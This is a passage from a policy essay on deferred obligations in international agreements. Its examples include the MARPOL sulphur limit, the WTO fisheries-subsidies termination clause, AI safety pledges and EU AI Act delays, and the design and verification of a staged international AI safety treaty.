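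A state that objects is not bound by the amendment but gains little, because other parties must not treat its ships more favourably than their own. Its ships still have to meet the new rule when they call at those parties' ports.

The North-East Atlantic emission control area is an example of the procedure at its normal speed. The IMO's environment committee adopted it at the end of April 2026, and on the usual timetable governments have until about 1 March 2027 to object, six months before it enters into force. The area covers waters up to 200 miles from the coasts of Greenland, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Ireland, mainland Britain, France, Spain and Portugal, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026). Fuel burned there may contain at most 0.10 per cent sulphur, a fifth of the limit elsewhere.

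| | Who adopts the change | Can a party stay out? | Time until it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Consensus, or two thirds with a majority of each group | Only by leaving the protocol | Six months after notice |
| MARPOL annex amendment | Two thirds of those voting | Yes, by objecting | At least sixteen months |
| WTO amendment on fisheries subsidies | Consensus | Yes, by not accepting | No limit; it took 39 months |

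Tacit acceptance weakens democratic control, because a government can become bound by a rule its parliament never voted on. It also removes only the delay after adoption, so it has not helped the Net-Zero Framework, which has not been adopted.

### The sulphur limit of 2020

In 2008 the parties to MARPOL agreed to lower the limit on sulphur in ship fuel from 4.5 per cent to 3.5 per cent in 2012 and 0.5 per cent in 2020. The last step depended on refineries producing enough low-sulphur fuel, and nobody could be sure twelve years ahead that they would. The parties therefore agreed to complete a review of the fuel's availability by 2018. The 0.5 per cent limit would start in 2020 unless they decided, based on the review, that ships could not comply, in which case it would start in 2025.

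This is close to the solution suggested earlier for the conflict between firm dates and new knowledge. The parties specified the question, the deadline for answering it and the only alternative date. The 2020 date would stand by default, so only governments that wanted a delay had to win a decision.

If refiners had expected a delay, they would have built less equipment, which could have helped to cause one, as with the solvent ban. The committee reduced this risk by confirming the 2020 date in October 2016, more than a year before it had to decide. This gave refiners and shipowners just over three years of certainty. A study for the IMO had found that supply would be adequate, while a rival study paid for by oil and shipping groups predicted shortages. The IMO later reported only 55 cases in 2020 in which a ship could not find compliant fuel, in a world fleet of more than 60,000 ships.

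Enforcing the limit required a separate rule, because an inspector who boards a ship in port can rarely prove what it burned at sea. In October 2018 the committee banned ships from carrying fuel above the limit for their own use, unless they had a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from the exhaust. Inspectors could then prove a breach by testing the fuel in the tank. The amendment took sixteen months to come into effect, so the ban began on 1 March 2020, two months after the limit it was meant to support. The exception also let owners comply by using scrubbers that discharge some of the pollution into the sea.

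### A fisheries agreement that may lapse

Governments spend about $35 billion a year on fisheries subsidies, about $22 billion of it harmful, according to *Three Countries Could Scuttle WTO's Fishing-Subsidy Limit Agreement*, an opinion article in The Maritime Executive. In June 2022 WTO members agreed to ban subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks without a plan to rebuild them, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. They left out the largest problem, subsidies that help build and run too many boats.

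The agreement entered into force on 15 September 2025, when 112 members had accepted it, one more than the required two thirds, according to PBS. The WTO's *Protocol Amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2022) contains the agreement's text. Under Article 12, the agreement terminates if members have not adopted "comprehensive disciplines" within four years, unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise.

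The WTO's textiles agreement also ended automatically, and the WTO once described it as the only one of its agreements with "self-destruction built in". South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025), a policy brief from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, therefore slightly overstates the case when it calls this clause unprecedented in WTO law. But the textiles agreement ended because its work was complete, and this freed trade, whereas the fisheries agreement would end because members had failed to finish it, and the subsidies it bans would become legal again.

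Several of the agreement's other dates fall close to or after its termination date in September 2029. Until September 2027, other members cannot challenge most subsidies that developing countries give for fishing in their own waters. If the agreement then lapses in 2029, those countries will have been fully subject to it for only two years. The first full review of how the agreement works is due by September 2030, a year after the agreement may have ended.

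Members have made little progress towards the missing rules. Two weeks after the agreement entered into force, the United States rejected the draft text as a basis for talks. Ministers agreed in March 2026 to keep negotiating towards their next conference, probably in 2028. Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) reports that the autumn 2026 meetings were for brainstorming and that proper negotiations should resume in 2027. By then, more than a quarter of the four years will have passed.

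### Whom the termination clause pressures

Drafters presumably hoped that the threat of losing the first agreement would push members to complete the second. Whether it does depends on what each member would lose. In the example below, which uses invented values, each member compares its possible outcomes with and without the clause.

| Member | Value of existing agreement | Value of further rules | Position without the clause | Position with the clause |
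|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coastal exporter | 5 | 4 | Supports further rules | Supports them |
| Moderate subsidiser | 3 | −2 | Opposes them (1 against 3) | Supports them (1 against 0) |
| Large subsidiser | 2 | −6 | Opposes them (−4 against 2) | Opposes them (−4 against 0) |

The clause changes only the moderate subsidiser's position. WTO members normally decide by consensus, so the large subsidiser can still block the further rules. It can also block a decision to keep the existing agreement in force, and it loses only 2 when the agreement lapses, while the coastal exporter loses 5.

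The real pattern looks similar. The Maritime Executive article names India, Indonesia and the United States as the countries that could stall the second agreement. Indonesia, the world's second-largest fishing nation, is one of 42 WTO members that have not accepted the first agreement and so are not bound by it, according to Trade β Blog. If that agreement lapsed, Indonesia's subsidies would be no freer than they are now, and it would lose only whatever it gains from other countries' restraint. Pacific island exporters, who catch or sell access to more than half of the world's tuna, have much more at stake. Kiribati and Tuvalu also benefit from the agreement, but they are not WTO members and have no say in whether it lapses.

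The opponents also object to the draft for reasons other than protecting subsidies. India and Indonesia want assurances that a deal will not harm small-scale fishers, according to SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies*. South Centre argues that the draft's sustainability test would let rich countries with good monitoring keep their subsidies, while poorer ones would struggle with the paperwork.

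Pressure on supporters also makes a weak deal more likely. In the example, the coastal exporter would accept further rules that leave it up to 5 worse off rather than let the agreement lapse. South Centre points out that Article 12 requires "comprehensive" rules but omits the words "and effective", which were in the original negotiating mandate. To save the agreement, members need only adopt the new rules, not ratify them. They could therefore meet the deadline with a text that takes years to enter into force, which would avoid the lapse but create another deferred obligation.

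The threat may not be credible. If there is no deal by September 2029, most members will probably prefer to keep the existing rules, and those who expect an extension have no reason to make concessions beforehand. In July 2025, before the four years had begun, one member proposed removing the link between the two agreements. South Centre thinks removing the clause would need a formal amendment, but the General Council can override the clause by consensus. WTO rules also allow a majority vote when consensus fails, though members almost never use it.

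Uncertainty about the agreement's future could weaken compliance in the meantime. *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (WTO, 2026) reports that 28 members had submitted 78 of the notifications the agreement requires by October 2026. The number of members understates coverage somewhat, because the European Union can report for all its member states. A fund had approved 43 grants, worth about $5.1 million, to help poorer members comply. A fisheries ministry with a small budget might still hesitate to build a monitoring system for rules that could end in 2029.

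A default would pressure the large subsidisers only if it left them worse off than a negotiated deal. For example, the agreement could have frozen harmful subsidies at their 2022 level for every member above a certain share of the world's catch, starting in 2029 unless members agreed otherwise. The sulphur limit worked roughly this way, because the stricter date applied if nobody could agree to change it. But WTO members adopted the fisheries agreement by consensus, so the large subsidisers could have refused a freeze in 2022 as easily as they can refuse further rules now.

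## AI rules and pledges with future dates

Governments and companies have made most of their promises about AI safety since 2023, so only some of the dates they set have arrived. Most of the companies that promised to publish safety policies by February 2025 did so, although the policies left much undecided. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI a few days before they were due to apply. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, had promised to pause development but withdrew the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it.

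### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to the voluntary promises in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each would publish a safety framework, a policy on how it would test its most capable models for severe risks and what it would do about them. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework was to set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies were to give details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. That gave them a deadline for publishing, but when a company had to stop developing or deploying a model would depend on the thresholds it set for itself.

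*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows that ten of the first sixteen signatories had published their safety policies by the end of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025.

| First signatories | Framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Published before the Seoul summit |
| Naver | Published in June 2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Published in February 2025 (xAI's was a draft) |
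| IBM, Samsung | Related documents, but no framework for severe risks |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None |

The commitments cannot explain the three frameworks that already existed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, September 2024) lists only one more, from Magic, which was not among the first sixteen. But six companies published frameworks in the days before the Paris summit or during it, so the deadline probably made them publish earlier than they would have otherwise.

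The deadline had less effect on the companies that missed it. Four more companies joined the commitments after Seoul, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, have published frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had not published one. In March 2026 the number of signatories with frameworks was still twelve, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund. None of the six original signatories without a framework in February 2025 seems to have published one in the following year. They faced no penalty for missing the deadline, and after the summit there was no new occasion when people would notice that their frameworks were missing.

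### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based largely on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

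The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. They also measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. A more serious problem is that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, although thresholds were part of the Seoul commitments. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. They met the publication deadline partly by deferring the content, much as treaty negotiators do when they leave an annex blank.

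Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that formal regulation would have to back them up. California's law SB 53 now provides some of that backing. It requires large developers to publish frameworks, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that the meaning of "violation" is unclear. A company can hardly violate a promise that it "may consider" a pause, so such a law could encourage companies to promise less.

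### The EU AI Act's staged dates

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed several of the dates. The Act's "high-risk" category includes standalone software for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
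|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
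| High-risk standalone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A rule may not be enforceable from the day it applies. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them for breaches until August 2026. National authorities also got their enforcement powers that month. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), enforcement could in practice begin only once each country had set up its authority.

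The amendment also loosened a rule already in force since February 2025, which required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI knew enough about it. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Why the high-risk date moved

The European Union said it postponed the duties mainly because the standards for how companies should comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Applying the duties in August 2026 would therefore have raised costs and risked interpretations that varied by country.

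The standards are voluntary, so companies could have complied without them. But a company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what the Act means by, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears. This is a good argument for some delay, particularly for small companies with no legal department.

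Amnesty International and European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, were among the opponents of the wider package that included the change. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities also raised concerns about postponing the protections while AI was developing so quickly. They suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Their suggestion fits the reasons for the delay better than a general postponement, because a company may need a standard to measure accuracy but hardly needs one to tell job applicants that software is helping to decide whether they are hired.

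The Commission's draft of November 2025 originally tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, as FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes. The duties for standalone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that this support was ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the member states removed this condition and kept 2 December 2027 as the start date.

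If the standards were ready in December 2026, the duties could have started in June 2027 under the Commission's draft. The final text makes people wait another six months for protection that companies could already provide. In return, companies know the date in advance, and nobody can delay the rules by disputing whether the standards are good enough.

The new text does not prevent another postponement if the standards are late again. The European Union stated that the Commission should have the support ready in time, but the amendment sets no penalty if it does not. Companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, so some of those who would benefit from a delay can influence whether it seems necessary. The sulphur limit for ships was less open to such influence, because its parties had agreed in advance what could justify a delay.

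The timing was also hard on companies that had prepared. Member states gave their final approval on 29 June 2026, and the amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It entered into force three days later, six days before the old deadline. By then, a company that took the original date seriously had already paid for most of the work, money it could have saved if it had expected the change.

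### Systems already on the market

The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the amendment that this exemption covers a type of system, not just individual copies. A company that lawfully sells one copy before the duties begin can keep selling others of the same design without meeting the new requirements.

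A company that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can sell a thousand more in 2029 without meeting the high-risk rules, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 has to comply from the start. The cut-off for this exemption was originally 2 August 2026, so the postponement gives companies another sixteen months to launch standalone systems that may never have to comply. The effects of the postponement could therefore last well beyond December 2027.

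This gives companies a reason to launch early, just as fishing fleets rushed to fish before the Phoenix Islands closed. Companies may gain less than the fleets did, because software changes often and a significant change ends the exemption. But a company might put off a major improvement to avoid the cost of compliance, which would leave people with a worse system for longer. Much depends on how strictly the authorities interpret "significant".

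Other parts of the Act give existing systems more time without exempting them permanently. Companies whose systems generate images, sound or text have until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of any system that was on the market before 2 August 2026. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes, whereas a private employer's unchanged hiring program has no such deadline. The postponement moved the date for new systems but not the 2030 deadline, so the gap between the two is now shorter.

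### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards when certain triggers were met, such as a model becoming capable enough to help people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. The policy described the next set of safeguards in detail but left later ones largely undefined.

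One of these triggers did lead to action in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards (ASL-3), which include software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that it could do this alone and at reasonable cost, and says the policy pushed it to develop stronger protections.

On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a third version. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, describe the main changes.

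| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft of models by states | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do AI research | A case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A later threshold, at which AI doubles the pace of progress, and no promise to make such a case |
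| Reports on overall risk | No regular series | Every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match more effective ones at other companies if the cost is similar. It also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding.

### The reasons and the critics

Anthropic's main argument was that the world would be no safer if it paused alone, because less careful companies would carry on and take the lead. This resembles the prisoners' dilemma between Arvia and Belmar. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to impose safeguards on everyone by the time its models became more dangerous, but it found that politics had shifted towards competition and economic growth. Some of the safeguards may also be more than any single company can achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation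 RAND, which found that the highest level of security against theft is not currently possible.

The triggers were also harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to show that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models exist before the results arrive. Anthropic says it introduced safeguards anyway in such cases. However, with no depositary to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, the company made that decision itself, and it had a reason not to declare a crossing because doing so could require expensive safeguards or a pause.

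Critics questioned whether anyone could rely on such promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the new version, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not adopt similar commitments, but he accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

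According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm limits accepts a little more risk each time. Williams and Freund were worried at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what it will do to a promise it would not keep. But they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more in return.

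The history of the exception supports the critics' doubts. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The third version dropped the promise. Anthropic's commitment weakened as the models that might trigger it came closer, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. The company may be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but that was also true in 2023, when the promise required almost no sacrifice.

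### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. The convention requires parties to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature that September, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

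The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In late October 2026, the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. If the other four ratifications came on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

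The EU's ratification counts as one of the five required, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of its 27 member states has signed separately. Unless one does, the three ratifications have to come from the fifteen other Council members that have signed, which include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. This group is much smaller than the Council's full membership of 46, though three is still a low threshold.

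Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives two reasons why governments are slow to ratify the convention. One is the usual work of winning approval at home. The other is that once the convention enters into force, the parties would meet regularly to monitor how governments carry it out, and could gradually settle what its broad terms require. The article cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now a government gets credit for signing it without having to change much at home.

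Some duties would still start later even after the convention enters into force. The convention lets each party choose how to deal with the risks from private companies. The EU has declared that it will do so through the AI Act, whose main high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. The EU consented to the convention in May 2026 and finished postponing those duties in July. The postponement is unlikely to breach the duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it enters into force, because the rules can still protect people when they start. But even quick ratification by other countries would not bring those protections forward in Europe.

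### American laws and the 2026 accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic notes that it is one of the laws requiring developers of the most capable models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These laws turn a promise like the one made in Seoul into a legal duty for the companies they cover. The date is firmer than the Seoul deadline because a company that misses it cannot just stay off a list, though New York's legislators could still change it.

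The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company, the Associated Press reported. The accord is not legally enforceable, but an auditor could still make a difference, because Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies' frameworks contained nothing on internal audits. However, an auditor can only check a company against the standards the company has accepted, and can check little if its framework is vague.

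A few days earlier, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. The two governments agreed to meet again but did not agree on any limit that would follow from the meeting, much as the climate parties put off the "features" of their pledges.

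### Buying chips before export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls show how buyers behave when they expect a restriction, although they are unilateral and so are not deferred obligations in an international agreement.

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of chips from Nvidia, partly because they feared tighter US export controls. About $1 billion was for delivery that year and the rest for 2024. Nvidia had designed these chips to stay within the 2022 US limits, and the United States extended the controls to cover them in October 2023. In November Tencent told investors that it had enough chips to develop its main AI model for at least a couple more generations. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese companies, including Huawei and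 Baidu, were stockpiling a type of high-speed memory used in AI chips. The United States restricted exports of that memory in December.

These reports are good evidence of stockpiling but not of its size. Companies everywhere were buying AI chips in 2023 because of the success of ChatGPT, so the Chinese firms would have ordered many of them anyway. The $4 billion of chips due in 2024 also came under the new controls before their delivery dates, so any that never arrived did not add to the stockpile.

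American officials announced tighter chip export rules on 17 October 2023 and planned to apply them after thirty days, but six days later they told Nvidia to comply at once. A government acting alone can shorten the wait like this because it does not need the buyers' consent. Its controls can also be broader than their purpose requires. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the United States was restricting exports of high-end chips to more than a dozen countries, which affected harmless uses as well as military ones.

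## Designing a staged AI safety agreement

The United States could cut short the wait before its chip controls because it was acting alone. Rival governments would need much longer to agree on limits to AI, and the technology would keep improving in the meantime. METR tracks this improvement by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster since 2024. In May and June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each put the recent doubling time at about four months, though the institute looked at tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time.

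If task length doubles every d months, it grows 2^(t/d)-fold over a wait of t months.

| Wait | Growth if it doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 512-fold |

If AI systems could do 16 hours of work when governments signed, two years later they could do about a month of full-time work at the slower growth rate, or about six months at the faster one. Nobody can currently confirm which rate is right. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, and the best systems had already reached that level. The table assumes that no limits apply during the wait, since an agreement that limited training would presumably slow the growth.

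Task length also doesn't measure danger. METR's tasks come mainly from software work, and a system that can repair a large program may have no useful knowledge of pathogens. Danger also depends on who can use the system and what safeguards are in place. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that researchers still find it hard to translate any benchmark result into a level of risk.

Waiting also weakens the limits themselves. Most proposals would restrict the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Better methods reduce the number needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates that Barnett cites. Suppose governments agree today on a limit of 10²⁴ operations but apply it in two years. At those rates, a company within the limit could by then train a model as capable as one that would take between 9 × 10²⁴ and 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations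 to train today.

### Existing proposals

The fullest draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They regard superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, as a threat to human survival. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft would also require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems.

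An appendix sketches a path to this treaty in six stages, which Scher and colleagues present as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

| Stage | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China renounce first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, begin tracking chips and start research on verification. |
| 2 | They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of major training runs. |
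| 3 | They lead negotiations on the training ban and test the checks. |
| 4 | The treaty takes effect. |
| 5 | Governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. |
| 6 | They put the solutions into practice. |

The order makes sense for building trust, because each government learns something about the other before it gives anything up. But no stage has a date, and companies can train models of any size until stage four. If the first three stages took three years, the length of tasks AI can complete could grow 35-fold to 512-fold before the first limit applied. Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI could make their draft less effective.

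Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a treaty that would limit AI training from the start but defer the conditions for raising the limit. A new organisation would have five years to propose those conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which governments promised research before they promised any cuts. Finke would apply the restrictions first because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did. Both setting conditions for lifting restrictions and deferring them are unusual. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke examined defines what success would bring the treaty to an end.

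An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution once an AI system reaches a stated capability. Anthropic's original policy, which set triggers for stricter safeguards, took this form, and a treaty could too. Such a duty requires little until there is something to guard against. However, Finke notes that nobody has yet defined capability levels that a determined developer could not get around.

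In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues combined the two approaches in a proposal for a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers training AI above a compute threshold would be audited, and a network of government AI safety institutes could halt the work if it found the risk unacceptable. The threshold is easy to state in advance, but the decision to halt depends on a judgement that negotiators cannot make beforehand.

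The longest planned wait is in Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

### How long a pause can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models whether two rivals could sustain such a pause. In the model, one country is six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which is still pausing. This is twice the original lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes. If it waits two years before resuming, it has far more chips and needs only 5.7 months. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within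 that time.

Gan gives each country 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. A country caught cheating falls back to 1.0. Let m be the average number of discoveries a month that monitoring would produce, and w the number of months available to respond. A cheat escapes with probability e^(−mw), so honesty pays if

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w.

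Each country must also gain at least as much from the pause as it loses to monitoring. Pausing together gives each country 1.5 more than racing. In Gan's model, monitoring at level m reduces each country's payoff by 27m, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Monitoring can stay within this limit and still deter cheating only while w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months in month 19. From then on, each country would lose more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it would gain from the pause.

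If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, no pause would be possible. Gan had no evidence for setting several of the payoffs, so these figures are not forecasts. The model also assumes that a country loses something decisive when its rival overtakes it for a while. Yet in Gan's example, a leader that ignores the cheating and waits out a 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced AI first. The more reliable finding is that cheating gets quicker as chips accumulate, so monitoring has to improve or get cheaper during a pause. Limiting the supply of new chips should help for the same reason.

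Even successful deterrence may not reassure anyone who fears a catastrophe. At the minimum level of monitoring that Gan considers enough, a cheater has a 32 per cent chance of being caught. That makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a cheater would still escape 68 per cent of the time.

### Which checks are ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long governments would need to design and introduce each kind of check. It assumes political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and most of its estimates are low-confidence.

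| Check | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Registers of chips and data centres | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images, whistleblowers and interviews | Under 1 year |
| Joint control of what enters and leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Comparing chips' power use and data traffic with known patterns | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by how quickly they answer signals | 2–4 years |
| Re-running parts of a declared training run | 1–5 years |
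| Tamper-proof devices that control what a chip can do | 2–5 years |
| A data centre that both rivals trust | 1–6 years |

These periods start when governments begin serious work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the tools a treaty would need most, including meters built into chips, proof of what a training run did, and hardware off-switches, were still in research and development in April 2026, about a year and a half after Scher and Thiergart wrote. Baker and colleagues likewise think that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation. But they expect that states could circumvent devices built into or attached to chips until much more research has been done.

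Location checks may arrive sooner. A trusted server sends a chip a signal, and the delay before the chip answers limits how far away it can be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this as possible with existing technology. Its view may be more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart's because they set a harder task, a system that could withstand a government using its own laboratories to extract a chip's secret key. Either way, a location check can reveal that a chip has moved but cannot recover it.

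Finding secret data centres is harder. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), only one analysis supports the claim that inspectors could detect a hidden site with the power of 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites might be detectable too, but the draft treaty requires monitoring of groups of chips with the power of just 16 H100s. Its drafters would rely on sales records, informers and inspections to find these groups, which works better for future chips than for those already sold.

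Limits on computing also leave companies free to find better training methods, so the draft restricts some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready for use.

Inspectors can often make up for missing technology if governments let them in. They can count chips and install cameras without any new inventions. The obstacle is political, since governments may refuse to open military sites or let a rival's inspectors read a company's code.

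### Choosing the terms

The duties that apply from the first day should prevent harm that later duties cannot repair. Barnett considers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Chips that have spread to unknown owners are also difficult to recover. A cap on the size of training runs and a ban on moving chips to undeclared sites therefore need to start at signature, through provisional application if necessary. More intrusive inspections can wait until the inspectors are ready, because a government that refuses inspections can change its mind.

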